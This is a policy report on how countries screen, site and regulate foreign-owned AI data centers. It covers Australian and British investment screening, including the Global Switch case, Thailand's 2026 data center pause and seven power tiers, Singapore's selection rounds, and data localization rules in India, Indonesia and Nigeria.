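In Australia, the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB) examines each proposal and makes a recommendation to the Treasurer, the country's finance minister, who decides. Clayton Utz's *Foreign investment* describes two tests, one for harm to the "national interest" and a narrower one for national security. The national interest includes economic effects, so the Treasurer can consider matters that a British minister can't. The Treasurer can block a deal or attach conditions under either test, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Foreign direct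 investment regulation guide Australia*.

The Australian Treasury's *Guidance Note 7 Business Investments* (2026) separates ordinary "notifiable actions" from "notifiable national security actions". The ordinary duty to file depends largely on a deal's value, but the national security duty does not. It applies when a foreign investor buys a direct interest in a "national security business", starts such a business or acquires national security land (Australian Treasury, *National security*). A direct interest generally begins at 10% (Colla, Galloway and Smith, *Navigating FIRB rules for national security businesses*, 2026). The investor must also file if it acquires a foreign parent company with such a business in Australia. An investor taking 15% of a data center's foreign parent could therefore need approval in Australia but have no duty to file in Britain.

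Whether a data center is a national security business depends largely on another law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. That act covers a commercial data storage or processing provider whose facility mainly serves government customers, or mainly handles important data for operators of other critical infrastructure, but only if the provider knows it has such customers. Important data includes personal records on at least 20,000 people. A covered provider must also register its ownership, report serious cyber incidents and maintain a risk-management program, which gives the government some oversight after the purchase.

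This definition depends on customers and their data, not on computing power. If the fictional campus were in Australia and hosted government systems, a buyer would probably have to file regardless of price. If foreign developers used all 100 megawatts to train models, the critical-infrastructure test might not apply, even though the campus would hold far more advanced chips. The Treasurer could still call in the purchase for up to ten years.

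Australia's Treasurer normally has 30 days to decide on a foreign investment application and can add up to 90 more. From January 2027 the government will aim to decide low-risk applications within 30 days, according to Bartier Perry's *Australia's foreign investment reforms*. The reform also brings closer attention to infrastructure and sensitive data. The Australian Treasury's *Australia's Foreign Investment Policy* (2026) lists these among the areas where officials will examine both economic benefits and security risks.

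Canada, like Australia, requires foreign investors to report businesses they start as well as those they buy. Japan sets a much lower threshold than Australia or Britain, and a foreign investor may have to file before buying as little as 1% of a listed company in a sensitive sector. The European Union's revised regulation, agreed in December 2025, requires every member state to have a screening system but leaves the final decision on each deal to the national government.

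### Global Switch in Sydney and London

Global Switch is a British company that provides space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. In December 2016 a Chinese consortium, Elegant Jubilee, bought 49% of it for £2.4 billion, according to *Global Switch* by the campaign group UK-China Transparency. The company had large sites in London and two adjoining data centers in Ultimo, in central Sydney, where Australia's Defence Department and several other agencies kept data.

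The sale took place in London but led to an investigation by Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB), according to The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* (2017). Four months earlier, the Treasurer had blocked the sale of 50.4% of Ausgrid, an electricity network in New South Wales, to investors from mainland China and Hong Kong. The government allowed the data center investment on strict conditions.

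The conditions separated the Australian business from the rest of the group. Allens (2024), the law firm that later advised on its sale, describes a standalone company under "strict ring-fencing arrangements". Global Switch's former owner kept legal ownership, while Global Switch had effective economic ownership, so its Chinese investors could benefit from the Sydney buildings without holding legal title to them. The government required this split, whereas investors might choose a layered structure themselves to get around a Thai cap on foreign ownership.

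Moriarty (2021), the head of the Defence Department, said in a public statement that FIRB had also set conditions on the site's operations and security, which its compliance team monitored continuously. He said such conditions can restrict the involvement of foreign citizens or require security vetting, but did not confirm that either applied at Ultimo. Defence also had its own protections there, including 24-hour guards and cameras.

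Defence decided to leave anyway, and planned to move its data to a government-owned site by September 2020 at a cost of up to A$200 million. It moved the most sensitive data out in May 2020 but missed the deadline for the rest, and took a new lease until September 2025 for A$53.5 million, according to iTnews' *Defence delays Global Switch data centre exit by up to five years*. iTnews' *Home Affairs, ASIC, ACMA leave Global Switch data centre* (2022) reports that those three agencies had left by July 2022 under a A$115 million project. Defence moved out in 2024.

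Chinese ownership grew in the meantime. Elegant Jubilee bought another 2% in January 2018, and the steel company Shagang became the majority shareholder in August 2019, according to Data Center Dynamics. The ring-fence mattered more after that, because it now protected the Australian business from the group's controlling owner rather than from a minority investor.

The Australian asset manager HMC Capital bought the Sydney site in late 2024, ending its foreign ownership. Allens gives the price as A$2.12 billion, while techpartner.news' *Global Switch Australia to come back under local ownership in $1.94bn deal* gives a slightly lower figure. The article also puts the site's capacity at 26 megawatts, about a quarter of the fictional campus's. UK-China Transparency found no proof that the Australian government had pressed for the sale, although the loss of government tenants may have encouraged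 it.

Moriarty said that Defence kept full control of its data throughout, so the conditions didn't necessarily fail. But the case shows that a government may not trust its own conditions enough to leave secret data in the building. It also shows why screening works better before a government becomes a tenant. The conditions probably cost the government little, but it budgeted hundreds of millions of dollars to move out.

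Britain imposed no comparable safeguards, according to UK-China Transparency. When an MP asked about the takeover of Global Switch, Prime Minister Theresa May replied that Chinese investment would continue. Britain's current screening act came into force five years after the first Chinese purchase and doesn't cover deals completed before November 12, 2020. The government therefore can't use it to review the Chinese purchases of Global Switch, but it could review a sale of the London business to a new buyer.

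### What an ownership review misses

A transaction triggers screening, but many changes at a data center don't involve one that the rules cover. Australia discovered a gap in its rules when its Northern Territory leased the Port of Darwin to a Chinese company. The lease didn't need approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board because a territory government granted it. The federal government then extended the rules to state and territory deals, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *New Critical Infrastructure Centre to advise FIRB* describes.

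New construction is a bigger gap for AI, because so much of the capacity is new and a foreign company that builds its own campus doesn't buy an existing data center. Australia addresses this by requiring approval to start a national security business, but the rule covers a new campus only if it meets that definition. Australia's March 2026 expectations for new data centers apply separately. Britain doesn't require buyers to notify the government when they purchase land or equipment. It can call in such purchases for review, but says it will rarely do so unless they involve sensitive technology or sites.

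British ministers may be able to intervene before a data center is built. The UK Government's *Applicability of the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, written for energy developers, treats an application for an operating license or grid connection as a possible acquisition of control, even if nothing has been built. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) show that the minister has already used this approach, in an order on an 80-megawatt battery site that a company gained control of through an electricity license. A data center also needs a grid connection, but the guidance doesn't address whether the same reasoning applies to a site that only consumes power.

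Leases and chip purchases can also go unreported. A company that rents a hall acquires a right to use property, which the British minister could examine, but the company doesn't have to report the lease. The current British rules on computing hardware cover companies that own processor designs or make chips, but not companies that only own large numbers of chips. If the larger tenant on the fictional campus filled its halls with 30,000 new B300s, neither company's ownership would change, and the tenant wouldn't have to report the purchase.

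The host may also approve an operator whose tenants change a year later. When the American company's lease ends, the Chinese-owned tenant could take over its halls without anyone buying a share in the operator. Remote users are even harder to reach by screening ownership, because a customer that rents chips by the hour doesn't acquire a stake in the building or the tenant.

### Conditions on owners and their enforcement

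A government can close some of these gaps by attaching conditions when it approves a deal. RETN, a telecom network operator in Britain, changed owners in April 2022. Three years later, the minister approved the change on the condition that RETN tell the government about possible contracts with public authorities, according to the UK Government's *Acquisitions of interest in RETN Limited by Laviks Limited and Astern GmbH* (2025). A similar condition could require a data center operator to tell the government before it leases space to a new tenant.

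Other conditions put someone inside the company in charge of security. When Dunlop Bidco bought Manx Telecom, the minister required the company to create a cybersecurity group, appoint a senior executive to oversee it and continue certain services for the British government (UK Government, *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited*, 2026). Reed Smith expects that data center buyers may also have to give a British company direct control, restrict access to sensitive information, or use security-cleared British citizens to protect it. A local director or security executive gives the host government someone to question and hold responsible, but that person may know little about what tenants run on their own chips.

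In Australia, conditions on foreign investment can cover where a company stores its data. McCullough Robertson's *FIRB Reforms Article Series* describes requirements to use facilities that are certified or on a list kept by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and to send compliance reports to the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB). A host country that wanted to know more about AI use could add a right to audit the operator. It could also require the operator to write inspection rights and customer checks into its leases, so that the conditions also reached tenants outside the deal.

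Screening depends on a deal taking place, so a government can't use it to impose new conditions on an owner that has been there for 20 years and isn't selling. For that, it would need a licensing system, like Singapore's, or another law. Conditions set when a deal is approved may also become outdated as a building changes from ordinary office servers to AI chips.

Public evidence of enforcement is much better for forced sales than for ongoing conditions. Besides the chip company's case, the British courts upheld an order requiring the owner of Upp, a broadband company, to sell all its shares in the company. The owner sold at a loss, according to Shoosmiths' *Judicial review mandates full divestment of broadband company shares for national security*. Courts can confirm that a company sold its shares, but it's harder for outsiders to tell whether a security executive has real authority or whether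 an operator reports every new customer.

British authorities publish a notice of each final order, usually with a summary of its conditions, but Dechert criticizes their annual report for not explaining the conditions or the concerns behind them. In Australia, Moriarty confirmed that officials monitored Global Switch but gave no results. In its 2026 policy, the Australian Treasury promises to strengthen enforcement and to remove or update "ineffective conditions" on existing approvals, which implies that some conditions have not worked.

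### Does screening deter investors?

Investors complain more about delay and uncertainty than about bans, which are rare. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26* (2026) points to concerns that the British system is too broad and that reviews start late. The wait for officials to accept a mandatory filing grew from seven working days to 11 in a year. McDermott's *UK Reforms National Security and Investment Regime* suggests that many will see adding cloud infrastructure and platform providers as excessive, and notes that companies could face criminal liability under definitions that are hard to apply. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, says the difficulty is that investors don't know which capabilities the government will decide Britain must control.

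The Cabinet Office replies that it clears almost every deal, within the time limit, and that filings rose by 16% to 1,324. These figures are strong evidence that screening doesn't stop most deals, but they don't measure deterrence, because an investor that stays away never files. The total is also a poor measure of foreign investment, because British investors were associated with 72% of the accepted filings. Parties withdrew only four deals after the government called them in for review, which is better evidence on deterrence, although some may have given up earlier.

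The burden also falls unevenly. By Dechert's count, China-linked investors accounted for 2% of British filings but 30% of the deals called in for a longer review. A Chinese buyer is therefore much more likely to face a long review than the overall clearance rate suggests. A government worried about Chinese control may want this, but it could hurt a middle power that relies on Chinese capital to build its data centers.

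Not screening owners may have financial costs too. UK-China Transparency argues that doubts about Global Switch's owners held back its value. It estimates that the company was worth £4.8 billion in 2016 and that its businesses, including the Australian one it sold, were worth about £6.3 billion in 2025. That is a rise of roughly 31%, even though the company also built new sites in that period. The comparison can't separate the effect of ownership from that of management, debt or location, but Australian agencies did leave the Sydney site after the ownership changed, and a data center loses rental income when its customers stop trusting it.

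Governments can reduce the delay for investors they already know. Australia is doing this with its 30-day target, which it applies based on the investor's record, the asset and the structure of the deal. Britain has rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal for a fast track for "allied" capital, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors*. The law firm also expects Britain's new rules to bring in more data infrastructure filings.

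## Deciding where data centers are built and how much power they get

A foreign company that builds a new campus can often avoid an ownership review, because it isn't buying an existing business. But it still needs land, a building permit, water and a grid connection, and in many countries public authorities or state utilities control most of these. Any of these permissions can work as a license, even if it isn't legally classified as one.

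Grid connections, building permits and tax incentives give a government different degrees of control over data centers. A utility that refuses a connection comes close to having a veto unless the company has its own power plant, because a data center's diesel generators are only meant for outages. Building permits give local officials a say over location and safety, but the officials are limited to the building categories in their rules. Tax incentives are the weakest tool, because a company that doesn't need them can turn them down and avoid their conditions. Thailand used all three in 2026, when it had no law written for data centers.

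### How Thailand lost count of its data centers

Data center investors in Thailand applied separately to power utilities, water authorities and local building officials. According to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026), each agency looked only at its own part of the project, and some data centers were registered as warehouses.

After a complaint about a data center being built next to a Bangkok hospital, the city's governor, Chadchart Sittipunt, said that data centers could apply for building permits as warehouses and that they should face some kind of environmental review (Stan, 2026, *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running*). Unlike ordinary warehouses, data centers can draw tens of megawatts and keep large fuel tanks. The energy ministry had just raised concerns about a Bangkok data center that it said was storing 200,000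 liters of diesel underground without permission (Gulf Times, 2026, *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules*).

Thailand's Board of Investment, which grants tax incentives, stopped approving new data center projects in April 2026, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand tackles data centre loopholes amid divided views* (2026). Withholding these incentives didn't stop construction, partly because the board had already approved many projects and partly because other developers had never applied for them. Only 11 of the 35 data centers operating in September had the board's backing. Telecom licenses didn't provide a complete register either, since only 26 operators held one in July.

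The official counts are hard to reconcile. The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026) gives a total of 42 data centers in February, seven more than officials found in operation in September. The February figure probably includes unfinished projects.

### The pause of September 2026

The Thai Cabinet agreed in August to set up a committee on data center policy, chaired by Finance Minister Ekniti Nitithanprapas. At its first meeting, on September 4, the committee put 166 projects on hold. These were the 49 data centers then under construction and 117 others still waiting for permission from at least one agency.

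The two groups were in very different legal positions. Danucha Pichayanan, who heads Thailand's state planning agency, told the news agency AFP that the government had no power to suspend the 49 builds, although many news reports said it had halted them. Gulf Times reports that the government only asked the developers to cooperate until clearer rules were ready. At least some of them stopped, since the government later had to work out how they could restart.

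The government had much more control over projects where construction hadn't started. Agencies could withhold approvals, and the state utilities could withhold power and water. According to the Thai news site RYT9, the deputy interior minister said the utilities were preparing to withhold supply even where they had signed agreements with developers.

The request to the 49 developers probably had some influence too, because a developer that kept building would still need power and water when it finished, and would have to deal with the same officials for years.

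### Seven tiers by power demand

The committee approved a draft policy on October 27, and the Cabinet adopted it on November 10. According to Poosuwan (2026), writing for the Thai news site ThaiPublica, the policy defines a data center as a building that needs at least 0.5 megawatts and provides data storage, processing or transmission to outside customers. It sorts data centers into seven tiers.

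| Tier | Total power demand | Where it can be built | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5 MW | No new restriction | Outside the new system |
| 2 | 0.5 to 5 MW | Commercial zones allowed | Environmental code of practice |
| 3 | 5 to 10 MW | Commercial zones allowed | Environmental code of practice |
| 4 | 10 to 20 MW | Commercial zones allowed | Environmental code of practice |
| 5 | 20 to 50 MW | Industrial zones only | Stricter |
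| 6 | 50 to 200 MW | Industrial zones only | Stricter |
| 7 | 200 MW or more | Industrial zones only | Stricter |

The fictional 100-megawatt campus would be in tier 6, and its site on an industrial estate should satisfy the zoning rule. Thailand bases its tiers on a building's total power demand, while Singapore bases its license thresholds only on the power for computing equipment. A Thai data center with inefficient cooling could therefore be in a higher tier than one with the same servers and more efficient cooling.

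In September the committee had considered treating every data center above 2 megawatts as an industrial facility, but decided this threshold was too low for the projects now on the market. Bangkok had received six applications, for between 9 and 23 megawatts each, so a project at the lower end of that range would fall below the 20-megawatt line and could still be built in a commercial district. Its effect on neighbors would then depend on the code of practice and the building rules.

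The threshold also gives developers a reason to ask for 19 megawatts, or to divide a large site into several smaller ones. They already have a similar incentive with fuel, because a site that stores more than 180,000 liters must be at least 200 meters from certain places, including hospitals. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand plans competitive selection for new data centres* (2026) reports that officials and companies discussed keeping storage below 180,000 liters so that the distance rule wouldn't apply.

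### What new projects have to meet

New data centers must meet minimum standards in four areas:

- location, land use and storage of backup fuel
- connections to the national power and water systems
- an environmental code of practice
- economic and social contribution

Thailand's proposed rules would limit noise at the edge of the site to 70 decibels and prohibit a data center from raising the temperature nearby by more than 1 to 2 degrees Celsius, according to The Korea Herald's *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centers* (2026). Operators would also have to recirculate their cooling water and test it before discharging it. According to Thai PBS Policy Watch's *จัดระเบียบใหม่ “ดาตาเซ็นเตอร์” คุมเข้มผลกระทบ-ใช้น้ำใช้ไฟ* (2026), they would not have to carry out a full environmental impact assessment. The code of practice would take its place, and the government still plans to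 consult on the details.

Projects that meet the standards will still have to compete for approval. Previously, developers applied directly for electricity, water or tax incentives. They will now submit competing proposals, and a committee will choose among them based on what they offer the Thai economy. Ekniti has mentioned income for Thais, help for small companies, links to the national AI strategy and progress toward net-zero emissions. He said the size of the investment would not be enough on its own.

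The contest is partly a response to speculation. More than 110 applicants had asked for over 30,000 megawatts, enough for 300 of the fictional campuses, but Ekniti said only about a quarter or fewer had real investment plans. According to a ThaiPublica report by kamon (2026), he said some had obtained permits or reserved power to resell them. Allocating scarce power to whoever asks first predictably encourages this. A contest makes speculation harder, although speculators can also write impressive proposals. Requiring a large deposit that developers lose if they don't build would probably screen them out better.

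The government hasn't yet said how it will weigh criteria such as jobs and clean power against each other. Until it does, developers can't tell what a proposal needs to win, and officials have a lot of freedom to choose.

The first contest may begin before the minimum standards are binding. Danucha expected new applications to open in early 2027, but the committee estimated that agencies would need 8 to 12 months to change their own rules before they could enforce the standards, which means between late June and late October 2027. If both estimates hold, the government will have to rely on its control of power, water and incentives until then.

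### Existing and pending projects

Thailand treats a project according to how far it had got by mid-August, when the regulation that created the committee took effect.

| Status of the project | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Already operating | Keeps running, with about a year to meet the environmental code |
| Construction permit issued before the cutoff | Can proceed once officials confirm that its permits are in order, with about a year to meet the code |
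| Construction permit issued after the cutoff, or no permit yet | Must meet the minimum standards and pass extra screening |
| Operating, but expanding beyond 20 MW | The expansion counts as a new project |

The committee's October resolution sets the cutoff at August 11, but The Korea Herald and Thai PBS Policy Watch give August 14 in their reports on the Cabinet decision. The difference matters to any developer whose permit was issued between those dates.

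The government became more lenient as it worked out the details. In September, Ekniti said the standards would apply to every project, including those that already had permission. The committee then concluded that it couldn't impose all the standards on developers with valid construction permits, and Danucha warned that retroactive conditions could damage the investment climate. An early permit is therefore more valuable, because it protects its holder from the zoning rule and the contest. To limit this, the Cabinet ordered a new check of the 57 projects that the Board of Investment had approved, to remove any whose backers don't intend to invest. Seventeen of the 57 were already operating, 20 had construction permits and 20 were still preparing.

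The expansion rule matters for AI because an operator that replaces ordinary servers with AI chips often needs much more power. If a 15-megawatt data center grew to 30 megawatts, the added capacity would have to meet the new standards. But if the operator replaced old chips with faster ones that used the same power, it wouldn't need a new approval.

### Singapore's pause and selection rounds

Singapore ran a similar contest several years earlier. In 2019 it stopped releasing state land for data centers, which were using about 7% of the country's electricity by 2020. When it lifted the pause in January 2022, two government agencies, the Economic Development Board and IMDA, invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity, instead of approving projects one by one as it had before.

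The first round opened in July 2022 with about 60 megawatts on offer. Applicants had to design for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better and meet the top level of Singapore's green building standard. The agencies also considered how much each project would strengthen Singapore as a hub for international business and data traffic. They received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to Microsoft, Equinix, GDS, and a joint bid by AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A second round opened in December 2025 with at least 200 megawatts and stricter efficiency rules, and Singapore chose the winners in August 2026.

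Singapore allocated only 80 megawatts, less than the fictional campus draws by itself. The small amount allowed Singapore to be selective, which Thailand may find harder if it wants to become a regional hub.

### Did the pause create Johor's boom?

While Singapore rationed capacity, data centers spread across the Malaysian state of Johor, just over the border. DC Byte, a company that tracks the industry, put Johor's capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024. The later figure includes projects under construction or only planned, so it greatly overstates the capacity in operation.

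Singapore's pause may well have pushed data center construction into Johor. Companies that couldn't build in Singapore could build in Johor, which is close enough to serve customers in Singapore with little delay. Singapore's shortage also outlasted the formal pause, because the first selection round released so little capacity.

A rough calculation suggests that projects displaced from Singapore explain only part of Johor's growth. Singapore had approved 768 megawatts on state industrial land over about five years, or roughly 150 a year. At that rate, it would have approved about 600 megawatts between 2019 and mid-2023, when it awarded 80. The difference of 520 megawatts is 40% of Johor's 1,300, assuming that every displaced project moved to Johor. The share could be higher if demand in Singapore would have grown faster than before, which is quite likely given the AI boom.

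Johor also had its own advantages, including cheaper land and power and a state government that wanted the investment. Capacity grew quickly in places that aren't next to Singapore, too. Thailand had 3,400 megawatts of data center capacity by February 2026, probably counting unfinished projects. Singapore's limits probably helped Johor grow earlier and faster, but much of the building would probably have happened somewhere in the region anyway.

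A host government can decide what gets built on its own land but has little say over how much gets built across the region. Narongchai Akrasanee, a former Thai commerce minister, has warned that investors could go elsewhere if Thailand misses its chance.

### Malaysia and Australia

Malaysia approves new data centers only if they are linked to AI and has turned away others for nearly two years, according to dig.watch's *Malaysia tightens rules on data centres*. The authorities want scarce power and water to go to projects with more economic value. The rule doesn't necessarily save power, because AI servers use a lot of it. Officials also can't tell from building plans whether a project is really for AI, since a hall of AI chips and a hall of ordinary servers can look much the same on paper, and developers have an incentive to describe their projects as AI. To enforce the rule after a data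 center opens, Malaysia would have to check what equipment the tenants install.

Australia has taken a softer approach. In March 2026 its federal government published expectations for data center developers on the national interest, clean energy, water use, local jobs and support for Australian research. They aren't license conditions, and state governments make most planning decisions. The federal government mainly encourages developers to meet the expectations by giving projects that do so priority in its own reviews. That may matter a lot to a developer in a hurry, but it wouldn't stop one that is willing to wait from ignoring the expectations.

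### Are resource rules a pretext for controlling foreigners?

Foreign operators have some grounds to suspect that Thailand's concern about water and noise is a cover for other aims. National data security was among the committee's original purposes, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026). In September, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul ordered rules against abuse by foreign operators, as Chaiyaporn reports in *Anutin Orders Rules to Stop Foreign Data Center Abuse* (2026). The telecom regulator's separate plan would cap foreign ownership.

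The criteria don't fit very well with the suspicion that Thailand wants an excuse to push foreigners out. The tiers depend on megawatts, and the noise limit is the same for Thai and American companies. Xinhua's *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026) lists the framework's main requirements, and none is a test of ownership. Ekniti also said that Thailand didn't want to block foreign investment, according to the Thai business daily Bangkokbiznews (2026). A minister would probably say that in any case, so the government's actions are better evidence. Two months after asking the 49 developers to pause, it offered those with early permits a way to continue that protected their projects from its strictest rules and didn't require them to sell shares.

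The stated reasons also match real events. Residents complained about a building next to a hospital, and applicants asked for far more power than they intended to use. Thailand has other tools for examining ownership. In November 2026, it tightened its checks on Thai shareholders who may be fronting for foreigners, including checks on where their money comes from (Thailand Business News, *Thailand Tightens Foreign Ownership Oversight While Opening Key Service Sectors*, 2026). Those checks are part of general company oversight rather than the data center framework.

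The requirement for an economic contribution is more open to abuse. Officials will judge projects on jobs, training and the role of Thai suppliers, and a Thai developer may find it easier to score well on suppliers. Because the government hasn't published a scoring method, it could also favor local bidders without saying so. Singapore's first round shows that a selection process doesn't have to favor local bidders, since companies from the United States, China and Australia won all the capacity. Thailand's choices in 2027 will be much better evidence of whether it treats foreign bidders fairly than its officials' speeches are. For now, the evidence suggests that the government wants foreign companies to build data centers but to pay more to do so.

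### What a power limit doesn't control

Site and power rules give a host country good control over where a data center is built, how big it gets and when it opens. The foreign owner can't move a substation or connect to the grid on its own. Officials can check the data center's location, size and opening date without entering a data hall, because buildings are visible and utilities meter the electricity.

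They give much weaker control over computing power. The fictional campus has enough power for 35,700 of Nvidia's B300s, or for about 71,400 of the older H200s at 700 watts each. The combined TPP would be

H200: 71,400 × 15,800 ≈ 1.1 billion

B300: 35,700 × 60,000 ≈ 2.1 billion

The campus could therefore nearly double its computing power by this measure without using more electricity. Much of the difference comes from the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers, so the gain would be smaller for work that needs higher precision. A government that caps megawatts still roughly limits computing power, but the limit rises with each generation of chips.

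The rules also barely address who owns the chips or uses them. Thailand's planned dashboard will show each project's location, status, power and water supply, and the planning rules that apply. As described in September, it had no field for tenants, chips or remote users. A change of tenant might not affect power demand. Site approval doesn't guarantee a supply of chips either, and new US rules could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

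A company that uses a data center only for itself may fall outside the Thai framework. In September the committee intended its minimum standards to cover such facilities, but the October definition includes only services for customers outside the operator's corporate group. Read literally, it would exclude a foreign AI developer that built a 200-megawatt data center to train its own models. Officials may have meant to exempt only small server rooms like those of banks, and the developer would still need a building permit and a grid connection. But the definition could leave out some of the largest AI projects. Thailand could include them by applying the size thresholds to every data center, as Singapore does with its data center license.

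## Requiring data to stay in the country

A country can have many data centers while its hospitals, banks and ministries still keep their records on servers abroad. Data localization laws address this by requiring companies or public bodies to store or process certain data inside the country. This gives foreign cloud companies a reason to put servers there, since they may otherwise lose those customers. How much AI work also moves into the country depends on exactly what the law requires.

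### Four forms of localization

Suppose a hospital in the host country wants an AI model to summarize its patient records. Each form of localization would affect it differently.

| Form | What the law requires | What it means for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | One copy stays in the country, but others may leave | It can still send records to a model abroad |
| Local storage only | All stored copies stay in the country | It may be able to use a model abroad that keeps no copy, depending on the wording |
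| Local processing | Any computing on the data also happens in the country | The model has to run on chips in the country |
| Ban on foreign access | People and systems abroad can't read the data | Foreign engineers can't look at records or logs, even to fix a fault |

Local processing does the most to bring AI chips into a country, but it may not bring very many. Suppose a large bank puts a billion tokens (word fragments) a day through a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, that takes

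2 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 2 × 10²⁰ operations a day

An Nvidia B300 can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves 10% of that in practice, it does about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the bank needs about five chips. Even 50 chips, to cover busy hours and backups, would be only about 0.1% of the 35,700 on the fictional 100-megawatt campus. If a law covered everyone in a country of 100 million people, and each person used 10,000 tokens a day, serving them would take about 4,600 chips, or 13% of the campus's total.

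These forms of localization affect where a developer trains its model only when it wants to train on the protected records. Otherwise, an American company can train on public text in Texas, copy the finished model to the campus, and use it to process the hospital's records there. If a developer does train on the records, the law may not settle whether the finished model can leave the country. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so a government that bans copies abroad should say whether the ban covers models trained on the data.

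Data localization rules don't determine who owns the chips either. The American tenant on the campus could comply by keeping the data on its own servers in a building owned by a Singaporean group.

### India's ban on copies abroad

India has one of the strictest rules, but it covers a narrow class of data. On July 20, 2026, the Department of Telecommunications issued rules for companies that build and run telecom networks. According to Fox Mandal's *DoT Introduces Data Localisation and Compliance Framework*, Rule 25(3) requires them to keep all their network systems, and the associated data and logs, in India. The notification, as quoted by Outlook Business, bars copies from being "routed, shared or made available outside India".

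The department had issued a similar rule for phone and internet services on June 24. The draft required only local storage, and the final version added the ban on copies abroad, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). A company therefore can't keep an offshore backup of its network data, and its engineers abroad may be unable to see the data even to fix a fault.

The July rules let the government approve remote access from abroad, with safeguards. It is unclear how this fits with the ban, because if an engineer in Singapore reads a log, it has arguably been made available there. Khaitan & Co (2026) expects this to raise practical questions, particularly for companies that manage their networks from one global center.

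Some data centers fall under the July rules through a category for "cloud-hosted" telecom networks. The Department of Telecommunications' *Cloud-Hosted Telecommunication Network Provider Authorisation* covers a telecom company's cloud equipment and the buildings that house it. Khaitan & Co notes that the category doesn't expressly cover ordinary hosting for other customers. If the campus were in India, the rules could cover a hall that ran a mobile operator's network, but probably not a hall next door that trained a language model.

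The rules are in force, and the department has implemented them on its application portal. But they apply to newly authorized companies. Existing phone and internet companies can keep their old licenses until they expire, so the new ban will probably spread gradually.

Officials can inspect network sites, including equipment on a customer's premises, and can come without notice if they consider the inspection urgent. But the auditors they appoint can't demand information that might harm a company's or customer's competitive position. An AI developer would probably claim this exception for the details of its training runs.

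### Indonesia's split between public and private data

Indonesia's main rule depends on who runs the system. The government's 2019 regulation on electronic systems, *Penyelenggaraan Sistem dan Transaksi Elektronik*, separates "public" operators from private ones. Public operators are state agencies and the institutions they appoint, except for financial regulators.

Article 20 requires public operators to manage, process "and/or" store their systems and data in Indonesia. Read literally, "and/or" might let an agency store its records in Indonesia and process them abroad. Baker McKenzie's *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data* (2025) gives a stricter interpretation, that public operators must both process and store personal data only in Indonesia.

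An Indonesian agency can store and process data abroad if the storage technology it needs isn't available in the country. A committee of ministries and agencies sets the criteria for what counts as unavailable. The exception applies only to a lack of storage technology, so a ministry that couldn't find enough AI chips in Indonesia would have a weak case for using it.

Under Article 21, private operators, including most private AI services, can keep their data in Indonesia or abroad. Either way, they must give Indonesian authorities access for supervision and law enforcement. Financial regulators set separate rules for financial companies.

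A ministerial regulation of March 2025 tightened the rules for public operators. An outside institution can be appointed as a public operator only if it is an Indonesian legal entity and operates a data center in the country, according to SSEK's *Deadline Ahead* (2025). A foreign cloud company could apparently qualify through a local subsidiary, since the criteria don't include a minimum Indonesian shareholding. Since March 2026, the ministry has been able to suspend or block systems that don't comply with the regulation.

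Indonesia also issued rules on sending personal data abroad, in Government Regulation 33 of July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* describes three main routes. A company can send data to a country on an official whitelist, use standard contract terms, or get approval for rules that bind its whole corporate group. It can rely on an individual's consent only for limited, one-off transfers.

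All three main routes depend on a data protection authority, which has to draw up the whitelist, write the contract terms and approve the group rules. Juwita (2026) reports in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* that the authority didn't exist in early September. From January 16, 2027, companies can be fined up to 2% of their annual revenue. If the government hasn't created the authority by then, companies will lack the main legal means of meeting their duties, although the body meant to enforce those duties won't exist either.

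### Nigeria's exemptions in return for investment

Nigeria's data localization requirements come from a mixture of laws, sector rules and government policies rather than a single law, according to Chambers' *Data Localisation in Nigeria*. The National Cloud Policy 2025 sorts data into four levels (Oke, *Regulatory Localisation And Digital Infrastructure*, 2026). Level 4 (classified) data must stay in Nigeria. Level 3 (highly sensitive) data must too, with tightly controlled exceptions. Organizations can host level 2 data abroad with legal safeguards, and level 1 data anywhere.

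The policy also offers large foreign cloud companies a temporary exemption. A company that commits to invest in Nigerian data centers by set dates can keep hosting some restricted data abroad while it builds. In return, it must agree by contract to spend money and train people in Nigeria. The exemption avoids requiring companies to use local servers that do not exist yet.

The exemption works only if the government is willing to end it. If a company misses its deadlines after ministries have moved their work onto its systems, officials must either disrupt their own services or grant more time. Nigeria could reduce this problem by renewing the exemption for short periods, with each renewal depending on a milestone that is easy to check, such as a completed building or a grid connection.

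Nigeria's *National Cloud Policy 2025*, published by the National Information Technology Development Agency, allows a foreign company to get provisional status as an "indigenous" provider. This could be worth a lot, because federal bodies have to prefer indigenous providers that have the technical capacity.

In August 2026, Nigeria's government announced a National Digital Cloud Policy, which offers investors help with electricity and with moving profits abroad if they commit to training and knowledge transfer, according to Templars' *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026). A foreign company will need to know how an exemption under the 2025 policy fits with the new one.

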